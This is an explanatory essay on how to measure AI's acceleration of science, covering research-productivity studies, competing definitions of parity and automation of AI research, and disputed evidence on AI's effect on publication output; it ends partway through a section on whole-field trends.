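# Will AI outpace human researchers? How to measure speed-up and parity, and what they would do to the pace of progress

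## What it means for AI to outpace human researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) already searches the scientific literature, writes code and analyses data, and in some fields it proposes hypotheses or proves theorems. Many people who build or study AI expect its share of research to grow in stages. In the first stage, AI speeds up human researchers, who still choose the questions and run the projects. In the second, it matches them, so that a field would lose about as much by giving up its AI as by giving up its people. In the last, AI does most research better without people than with them. The claim that AI will outpace human researchers means that science will go through most or all of these stages, and that progress will get faster along the way.

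Economists trace much of the long-run growth in incomes to new ideas, so a lasting rise in the rate of discovery should eventually raise living standards. If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up again. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, note that such a loop could in principle make the growth rate itself keep rising, though they add that friction usually slows real systems long before growth becomes infinite. Believing too early that AI outpaces human researchers can do harm. The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, worries that university administrators will expect more output from fewer people, and that funders will think AI can make up for cuts to research budgets.

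### Effort, productivity and progress

Research effort is the total amount of research work that people and AI do, measured in equivalents of one skilled human researcher. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of that effort, so the rate of progress equals effort times productivity. A field that improves its product by 10% a year with 1,000 researchers has half the research productivity of one that does so with 500.

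Economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is economic output per unit of labour and capital combined, as a proxy for progress across a whole economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes TFP growth as the part of GDP growth left over after accounting for increases in labour and capital. If output grows by 3% in a year and extra workers and machines explain 2 percentage points of that, the remaining point is TFP growth. Better technology raises TFP, but so does anything else that gets more output from the same inputs, such as workers moving from badly run firms to well-run ones.

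Counting papers is easier but much less informative. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. How much the batch advanced mathematics depends on what the manuscripts contain and what other people can do with them, not on how many there are. Blekhman thinks publication counts were never a good proxy for scientific productivity, and that AI makes them a worse one because it makes papers easier to produce without making knowledge easier to gain.

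### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known measurement of research productivity comes from computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it held well for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

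A doubling every two years is growth of around 35% a year. If the research effort of the early 1970s counts as one unit, that unit produced 35 points of yearly growth. Decades later, the industry used 18 units to produce the same growth, or a little under 2 points per unit, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold. In the working paper that came before the published article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put the decline at about 6.8% a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in some 43 years.

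Research productivity has also fallen outside chipmaking. Bloom and colleagues found it falling by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for the medical advances that cut deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the US firms they sampled. For the US economy as a whole, they divided TFP growth by research effort. They measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual products (software, but also books and films) divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than 2.

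### What the fall in research productivity shows

Few people dispute that research effort has grown enormously while growth rates have not, but economists disagree about whether this means ideas are getting harder to find.

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure an idea. The study counts an idea as a percentage improvement, so a doubling is worth the same whether the chip starts with a thousand transistors or a billion. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, questioned this. By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Compared with that, needing a couple of dozen times as many researchers looks like a modest increase. (At one doubling every two years the count is nearer 22, which doesn't change the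 argument.) Bloom and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The percentage is still the sensible measure for living standards, since people experience growth as a proportion of what they have, but an 18-fold fall in research productivity does not mean that a chip engineer today gets less done than one in 1971.

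Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to the timing behind the 18-fold and 41-fold figures, which divide a period's growth by the number of researchers at work in that same period. Research affects productivity after a delay, by adding to a stock of knowledge that keeps raising productivity for years and then partly goes out of date. When research effort is rising fast, some of the growth from today's research has yet to occur.

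Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the decline in research productivity comes from a fall in the average ability of researchers. The share of the US labour force in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. If most of the people best suited to research were already in it, the newcomers would have been weaker on average. Ability can't be observed directly, so they infer it from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. In their model, average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded.

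That estimate covers the whole economy, so it does not apply to the chip figure, but it can be compared with the economy-wide decline. US research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s. Halving average ability explains a factor of about 2, which leaves a factor of about 4. The two teams measure research labour differently, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that weaker recruits explain a real part of the decline, though not most of it.

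More direct evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. In a supplement to the later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two generations of young Americans who took the same aptitude test. Among those who became scientists and engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later generation, but scores among other workers showed no such change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year and the type of technology. Ekerdt and Wu note that less experience could produce the same pattern, and so could a growing body of knowledge that newcomers have to learn before they can contribute.

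The most recent challenge, and a more fundamental one, comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and examined separately the link from research to patents and the link from patents to growth. Firms got more patents per unit of research input over time, and the link between a firm's patents and its labour productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms had apart from their patents fell. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), argues that if something else is holding firms back, millions of artificial researchers might produce many more ideas without causing a boom in growth. That something might be the slow spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, or an ageing population.

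There are two reasons not to accept this fully. Patent counts have the same weakness as paper counts, since firms can file more patents on smaller ideas. And the drag on firms' growth cannot explain the chip result, because transistor density is a physical quantity that does not depend on how well firms are doing. It seems safest to say that in chips the same percentage gain really did come to need far more people, and that for the economy as a whole the cause is still unsettled.

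### Why AI might change this

What AI could do depends on the cause. If the remaining ideas are harder, AI faces the same difficulty as human researchers. If part of the problem is that each new recruit is weaker than the last, AI avoids that part, because every copy of a good system is equally able.

In its case for a golden age of science, the economics blog Noahpinion first lists the advantage that AI researchers can be copied. More chips and data centres mean more researchers, without waiting for a larger or better-educated population. A human scientist takes decades to train and then years more to reach the edge of a field, while an AI system can absorb the literature quickly, and every copy has whatever the others learned in training. The copies can also work on many questions in parallel. It is less clear whether a huge number of agents can solve a single hard problem much faster than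 a few can, and Noahpinion leaves that open.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how many AI copies could run in the future by multiplying three yearly trends: about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much money spent on hardware, and algorithms that need only a third of the computing for the same result. Together these give roughly tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Ten years of that growth would multiply it by 10 billion, so for every copy running today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in a decade.

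The chip industry had to raise its research effort by about 7% a year to keep progress steady, which is far less than tenfold a year. But the tenfold growth is in an input, and it becomes research effort only if the copies can do the research. Genewein and colleagues warn that more capable systems may each need far more computing, and that much of the new capacity may go to other uses. Still, if even a small part of that growth became useful research effort, effort would rise far faster than it did in the chip industry, where an 18-fold increase over decades produced only steady progress.

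### Where the idea of stages comes from

The final stage of automating research was described first. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He described almost no intermediate stages in which people and machines share the research. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described such stages in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated AI as a continuation of ordinary automation, taking over one task after another in producing both goods and ideas, and showed that the tasks still left to people could hold back overall progress. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra has since named the later stages and defined thresholds for them.

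The most widely quoted forecast of what the last stage would bring comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he is not a neutral party, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for others to challenge it.

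Amodei bases his estimate of ten times on a small number of discoveries. He guesses that major new tools and techniques, which arrive about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for some 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes. So Amodei thinks someone clever enough could make many more by connecting what is already known. His estimate stays well below a hundred times because experiments can't be rushed and some discoveries need others to come first. He says himself that this is an informed guess, and no measurement supports the step from "talent matters" to "ten times".

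Sceptics reply that thinking may not be the bottleneck in science. Blekhman argues that the pace depends on growing cells, recruiting patients, winning grants and getting through review, and that AI improves almost none of these. Human judgement may be another limit. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat it as indispensable wherever data are scarce and someone has to weigh the context.

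### The order of the steps

Judging the claim starts with definitions. Without an agreed test for "powerful AI", two people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether Amodei's ten years have begun. The next step is to decide what counts as research output, because otherwise a large number of papers could be mistaken for progress. It is then possible to measure how much faster people work with AI and, separately, how much AI can do without people, since a tool can greatly help its user and still fail alone.

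Most of that evidence comes from single tasks. The next step is to work out what it implies for a whole project, including the experiments that run no faster than before. That project-level result is needed before using an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort into a rate of progress, to ask whether gains in AI research feed back on themselves. Effects on the economy come after that, because a discovery has to reach firms and patients before it can raise TFP. Forecast dates come last, because forecasting any stage requires a definition of the stage and a measured trend to extend.

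## How to define the stages from speed-up to AI-led research

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, Cotra defines the later stages by how much a field's output would fall if all the people left, and how much it would fall if all the AI were removed instead.

In every major industry so far, losing the people would stop all output. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work on a modern farm, but they need people to run them. A field reaches adequacy when machines could first make some progress by themselves, however slow. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, because they only add overhead. Cotra compares supremacy to chess, where a person paired with a strong program can only avoid doing harm by deferring to it on every move.

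Cotra also sets a stricter threshold, somewhat past parity, for what she calls the full automation of AI research and development (R&D). AI R&D counts as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure arbitrary. The test removes staff from only one company, so its AI could still learn from new papers by people elsewhere, which would stop appearing if every human researcher in the field left.

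Nobody will run these experiments because, as Cotra points out, no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just keep it going. AI may therefore reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra guesses that it has not done so yet in AI R&D. She thinks that if teams of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had to replace all the people, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks.

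A usable test has to specify how long the human researchers are absent, since a one-day absence would slow research very little. It also has to specify what "no AI" means. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a version of parity that compares firing all the humans with going back to the AI of 2020.

### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

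The losses would be shares of the credit only if the AI and the people worked independently, like two mines that produce 76 and 24 tonnes of ore. In that case, a 76% loss from removing the AI would mean that the people account for the other 24%.

In most research, humans and AIs need each other. Similarly, Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. Those losses add up to more than 190% because most of the harvest depends on both and is counted in each loss. The sum can also be less than 100% if either group could do nearly all the work alone, since losing one of them would then reduce output only slightly.

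### A project with ten steps

Suppose a research project has ten consecutive steps that each take a person the same time. AI does eight of them 20 times faster. On the other two, say choosing the question and judging the result, AI takes k times as long as a person to do equally good work. People keep doing those two steps as long as k is above 1.

The whole project takes 1 unit of time when people do everything. With AI, the eight fast steps take 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.04 and the two human steps take 0.2, for a total of 0.24, so the project is about 4.2 times faster. If the AI disappears, the project takes 1 unit again and output falls by 76%. If the people disappear, the AI has to do the two human steps too, and the project takes 0.04 + 0.2k, where k is how many times as long as people the AI takes on those steps.

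| k | Time for AI alone | Output lost without people | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.04 | 98% | Adequate, not at parity |
| 4.8 | 1.00 | 76% | Parity |
| 4 | 0.84 | 71% | Past parity |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 25% | Cotra's line for full automation |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0% | Supremacy begins below this |

The speed-up is 4.2 in every row. It would still be 4.2 if the AI could not do one of the last two steps at all, and the field would then not even be adequate. So we can infer little about parity from a large speed-up, even a carefully measured one.

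This is because both losses are measured from the same output, that of people and AI together. That output cancels out when the losses are compared, which leaves a comparison between AI alone and people alone. In the example, parity comes when the AI alone needs 1 unit of time, the same as the people alone. If the AI did its eight steps instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 5, and parity would move only from k = 4.8 to k = 5. An AI that did all ten steps at human speed would just reach parity without speeding up the work.

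Real projects are messier because steps overlap, AI is often worse at a step and not merely slower, and people waiting for the AI can start something else. But the gap between speed-up and parity still matters in practice. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking that AI R&D could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. Anthropic itself has sketched such a future. In it, The Decoder reports, people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The work might still stop if those 100 people left.

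### Parity as a quantity of research effort

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse instead define parity by research effort. They measure AI's effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. The name "effort parity" distinguishes this from Cotra's term.

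Effort parity requires a speed-up of only 2, so the ten-step project is past it whatever the value of k. Its researchers finish about 4.2 times as many projects as they would without AI, and matching that with people alone would take roughly 4.2 times the staff. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe parity as the point when AI can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, and an AI with k = 50 is a long way from that. A claim that AI has reached parity with human researchers could therefore be true on their first description years before it is true on their second.

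They chose a measure of quantity because they want to know what happens afterwards. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year at most, and they expect AI effort to grow many times faster and soon make up nearly all of the total. The extra AI effort will translate into progress only if it can replace people in every step. It can't do that in the ten-step project while k is high, so the two human steps hold the speed-up below 5 however much AI the project adds to the eight fast steps.

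### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Companies usually define their stages by what a system can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how much it may cost, or how much help it may have. OpenAI judges the result by its own measurements, and in September 2026 it declared the goal met.

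The next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is less clearly defined. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it in October 2025, he called it only "a legitimate AI researcher", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean a system that runs entire research projects by itself. Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". A system could run whole projects without choosing good questions, and it could do both while people still decide which results to pursue. If that supervision proves essential, an automated AI researcher could exist before AI research is even adequate in Cotra's sense.

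### The superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, defines its stages more exactly. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets two conditions for a superhuman coder. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must finish the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition excludes choosing which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for the best researcher's whole job, including that choice.

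In the ten-step project, a superhuman coder would take over the steps that involve writing code, and the definition puts no limit on k for the rest. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have research judgement at least as good as that of a median researcher at a leading company. If they are right, superhuman coding and parity might arrive close together, though the definition doesn't require this.

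In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give each stage a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that one week of work on AI software achieves as much as five weeks would without any AI from after 2024, with roughly the same computing power. They assign 5 to the superhuman coder and 25 to the superhuman AI researcher. They assign 250 to a later stage, in which AI is far better than the best people at AI research, and 2,000 to the stage after that, in which it is far better than them at every kind of thinking.

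These multipliers are forecasts of each stage's effect, based on thin evidence. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume coding gets about 100 times faster. They then guess how much this would help a lab whose experiments still take time to run, for example by letting it concentrate its computers on one project or catch bugs before an experiment starts. Their guesses multiply to 5.8, which they round down to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high. They settled on 25 because two other estimates, both based on small surveys of AI researchers, were 24 and 26.

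The superhuman AI researcher also has to match the best people across the whole job, so its arrival depends on whichever skill AI masters last. A forum comment, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, describes a hypothetical AI that is vastly superhuman at 150 research activities, moderately so at 40 more, and no better than people at the last 10. That AI would miss the milestone even though it would change the field enormously. Even if the last 10 activities made up only 1% of the work, they would limit the speed-up in progress to at most 100 times.

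### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic grades AI's role in its work task by task, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 at Anthropic would mean that AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution without anyone's help.

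Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic's ratings depend on its AI model Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal chat and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how Anthropic does each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned each kind a level. The result, that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI R&D, therefore measures a share of the work, not speed or output.

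Even 100% at level 4 would not show that AI research was adequate, because a person would still start and approve every task, and everything could stop without people. A list of human tasks can also understate AI's progress. Epoch AI notes that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and might never need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing a memo summarizing results for colleagues.

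### The definitions compared

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the extent of automation as well as its effects on progress and on people's ability to oversee the work. The last column of the table similarly distinguishes capability (what a system can do), quantity (how much of the work it does or could replace) and output (how much progress results).

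| Stage | What it requires | Who judges it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (Cotra) | Some progress with no people at all | Outside estimate | Output |
| Parity (Cotra) | Losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people | Outside estimate | Output |
| Full automation of AI R&D (Cotra) | The leading company's progress slows by less than 25% without its technical staff | Outside estimate, using benchmarks | Output |
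| Supremacy (Cotra) | Output would rise without people | Outside estimate | Output |
| Effort parity (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | AI contributes as much as twice the number of human researchers would add | Outside estimate | Quantity |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks, some of them several days long, under human direction | OpenAI | Capability |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Research under human supervision; accounts of the rest differ | OpenAI | Capability |
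| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Coding 30 times as fast as the best engineer, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | Forecasters | Capability, at a set speed and cost |
| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | The same for the best researcher's whole job | Forecasters | Capability, at a set speed and cost |
| Level 4, "leads" (Anthropic) | AI completes most of a task and a person approves it | Claude | Quantity, as a share of tasks |
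| Level 5, "autonomous" (Anthropic) | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Claude | Quantity, as a share of tasks |

Effort parity is probably among the easiest of these to reach, since AI only has to add as much research as doubling the human workforce would.

### How the definition moves the date

Suppose that in the ten-step project k is 50 today and halves every year. Effort parity would already have happened. Cotra's parity would arrive in about 3.4 years, her threshold for full automation in 5.2 and supremacy in 5.6. The measured speed-up would stay at 4.2 throughout. People who agreed on all of this could still give four different dates for when AI matches human researchers, depending on which milestone they meant.

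Real forecasts also vary with the definition used. Cotra writes that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. The Redwood Research forecasts show a smaller gap, with medians of early 2031 for parity in AI R&D and mid-2032 for AI that outperforms top experts.

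The gaps would shrink if AI research sped itself up. Cotra expects this, and guesses that supremacy in AI research would follow parity within a year. She still expects some milestones to take much longer. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says only that self-sufficient AI, which could sustain itself without people, is more likely than not within ten years.

### Why fields will reach the stages at different times

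AI research has the advantage that most of its steps take place on a computer. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master running experiments before choosing them, because checking whether code works is easier than checking whether an experiment was worth doing. In the ten-step example, choosing experiments would be one of the steps where k is high. Cotra treats the production of AI, from chip factories to power plants, as a separate field that reaches each stage later, because it also requires robots and many physical skills.

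Laboratory biology needs physical skills too. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, but someone still has to test the winning hypotheses. AI is below adequacy in biology if neither it nor the machines it controls can handle the cells or treat the patients, however good the hypotheses are.

Waiting also limits the speed-up. Suppose five of the ten steps are waits, for cells to grow or a drug to act, and take the same time whether people or AI run the project. Of the other five, AI does four 20 times faster and people do one. The project now takes 0.62 units, a speed-up of only 1.6. Parity still comes at k = 4.8, but Cotra's 25% line moves from k = 1.4 to about 3.1, because AI's slowness on one step matters less in a longer project. With good enough robots, a science with long waits could therefore count as fully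 automated sooner than one without them, but still not progress much faster than before. According to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic concedes that even AI able to improve itself could not find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting those decades.

Mathematics may well be the first science to reach adequacy. It needs no laboratory and involves little waiting, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean, so AI could go on proving theorems without humans. It is less clear whether those theorems would count as progress. If every correct new theorem counts, AI might already produce some output without mathematicians. But if a result counts only when other mathematicians find it useful, removing all of them would cut output to zero by definition, and the field could never become adequate.

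## How to choose a measure of scientific output

Every science has difficulty deciding what counts as output, and mathematics is an extreme case. The things that are easiest to count tend to be the furthest from progress. The most direct signs of progress can take years to appear and have many causes besides research.

### From papers to productivity

One academic's output shows how easy papers have become to produce. The blog post *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) counts 258 working papers that Polson had posted since January to SSRN, a social science repository. Six went up on 26 August, the day of the count. According to the post, any one of the papers reads like a few months' work.

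Citations depend mostly on other researchers, so authors can't raise them at will. But when reference lists get longer, the average paper can gain citations without becoming more important. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reference lists have been getting longer in all five disciplines it covered. The growth has recently sped up in the health and life sciences, perhaps because researchers there have begun to search the literature with AI.

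Patents share the weakness of papers, though an examiner removes some of the filler.

A disruption score uses citations to separate new directions from additions to old ones. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, mention the criticism that changing citation habits alone could change the score. They also note that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, does not count as disruptive by this measure. The score is therefore a poor guide to what AI does for science.

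Counting only the findings that other teams have replicated with new data would remove many false ones. But replication is slow, and researchers choose which findings to test. Often they can't even rerun the original analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a check of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, and 93% of those authors did not share them.

Measuring output by solved problems that were stated in advance prevents the solver from fitting the question to the answer. Mathematicians keep lists of open conjectures, and AI research has fixed benchmarks, which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines into one score per model. The easy problems on any list tend to be solved first, so fast early progress may not last.

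Writing more papers does not in itself raise crop yields, chip density or years of life. But these measures also depend on many things other than discoveries, such as fertiliser, factory spending and smoking. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the measure closest to living standards, but it depends on even more of these other factors.

All these measures normally cover the combined output of people and AI, so at best they show a speed-up. Detecting parity in real data would require applying the same measure separately to projects that AI runs alone and projects that people run without AI. The parity column below describes that comparison. The time lags are rough estimates.

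| Measure | With a speed-up | At parity | Time lag | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | More per researcher | AI alone may match people long before parity | Weeks to months | AI makes papers cheap |
| Citations | More per researcher, if others use the work | AI-only work attracts as many as human work | Two years or more | Reference lists get longer, and fashions change |
| Patents | More per unit of research spending | Hard to see, because applications name people as inventors | Two years or more | Firms can patent smaller ideas |
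| Disruption scores | No clear change | AI-only work scores as high, which says nothing about its quantity | About five years | Citation habits change |
| Replicated findings | More findings a year that hold up | AI alone produces as many that hold up | One to several years | People choose what to replicate |
| Problems stated in advance | The list shrinks faster | AI alone solves as many as people alone | Days to years | Easy problems go first |
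| Physical performance | Faster yearly improvement | AI-only programmes improve as fast as human ones | Months for chips, decades for lifespans | Money, weather and habits matter too |
| TFP | Faster growth, eventually | No visible sign, because nobody can split an economy in two | Years to decades | It includes every other gain in efficiency |

### Three times as many papers

Most of the evidence so far uses the measures at the top of the table. The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics to keep the use of AI separate from its invention.

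To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model called BERT on titles and abstracts, starting with examples from eight AI journals and conferences. They then used the model to find other publications that mostly carry AI papers, and trained it again on those. Twelve experts labelled a sample by hand, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the AI papers and raises few false alarms. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

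Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (Physics World, 2026) reports that physicists who used AI received 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't. Junior researchers who used AI also came to lead projects 1.37 years sooner. AI-assisted papers had 19% fewer authors, so bigger teams don't explain the extra papers.

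For science as a whole, the results look worse. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how wide a region a random batch of papers covers. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63% smaller than batches of conventional ones, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. They also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. This "follow-on engagement" was 22% lower when the earlier work was an AI paper. They attribute these results to AI drawing people to subjects with plenty of data, where many of them work on the same problems without building on one another's work.

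These comparisons are between groups that differ in more than their use of AI. In the career analysis, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing at least one AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do that. If AI papers were spread among authors at random, at the overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with one paper would have a 0.75% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with twenty papers would have a 14% chance. Well-funded laboratories may also adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

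The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers make up under 1% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics. Bekkerman and colleagues looked directly for a change in the variety of topics, using the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety stayed flat in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began well before 2022. It also seemed to fall sharply in the health and life sciences, but removing 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and author contributions showed that most of that decline came from journals adopting the same boilerplate.

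Hao and colleagues also cover mainly older forms of machine learning, and they call their results for the period since ChatGPT preliminary. A model given only a paper's title and abstract will usually fail to detect that a chatbot wrote some of the code.

### Language models and preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on chatbots themselves in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word choice between the rewrites and the originals to flag later abstracts that a language model had probably helped write. They dated each author's adoption from the first flagged abstract and compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who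 had no flagged papers.

Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. It rose by 52.9% on bioRxiv, the biology repository, and by 59.8% on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43% and 89%, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing up results in English, which gets papers out sooner but doesn't produce more findings.

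Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dates adoption. An author who posts four papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged than an author who posts one. The month before an author's first flag by definition contains no flagged papers, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Output then seems to rise even if nothing about the author has changed. In the simplest version of their model, a detector that flags a share p of papers at random makes output appear to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

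A replication study checked the estimated rise in authors' output after they adopt AI by replacing the AI-text detector with markers that had nothing to do with AI. When an author "adopted" the word "data", "paper" or "find" by using it in an abstract, output seemed to rise by about 45% on average, compared with 43% for the real detector in the same replication. The detector also gave a rise of 12% for 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

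Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), that the flaw is real, but argue that it is too small to explain the whole result. At its looser setting, their detector flags 14.7% of papers, and at that rate the formula gives an illusory rise of about 17%. They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, they identified LLM users from papers posted in 2023 and compared those users' output in early 2022 and early 2024. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, though this includes any general growth in posting over those two years. Another design, whose control group included future adopters, gave a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. The same tests found no effect in data from before ChatGPT.

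People who used language models probably posted more preprints, but 7% to 25% more seems a better estimate than the original headline figure of 36% to 60%. Nobody in the dispute claims to have shown that the models caused the increase. The data also stop in June 2024, before AI agents could carry out much research work, so we can learn little from them about today's systems.

### Whole fields since 2022

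If AI has a large effect on individual researchers, that effect should eventually show up in the total output of their fields. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked for it in the records of almost all arXiv papers from the past twenty years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields showed at most a slight, recent acceleration.

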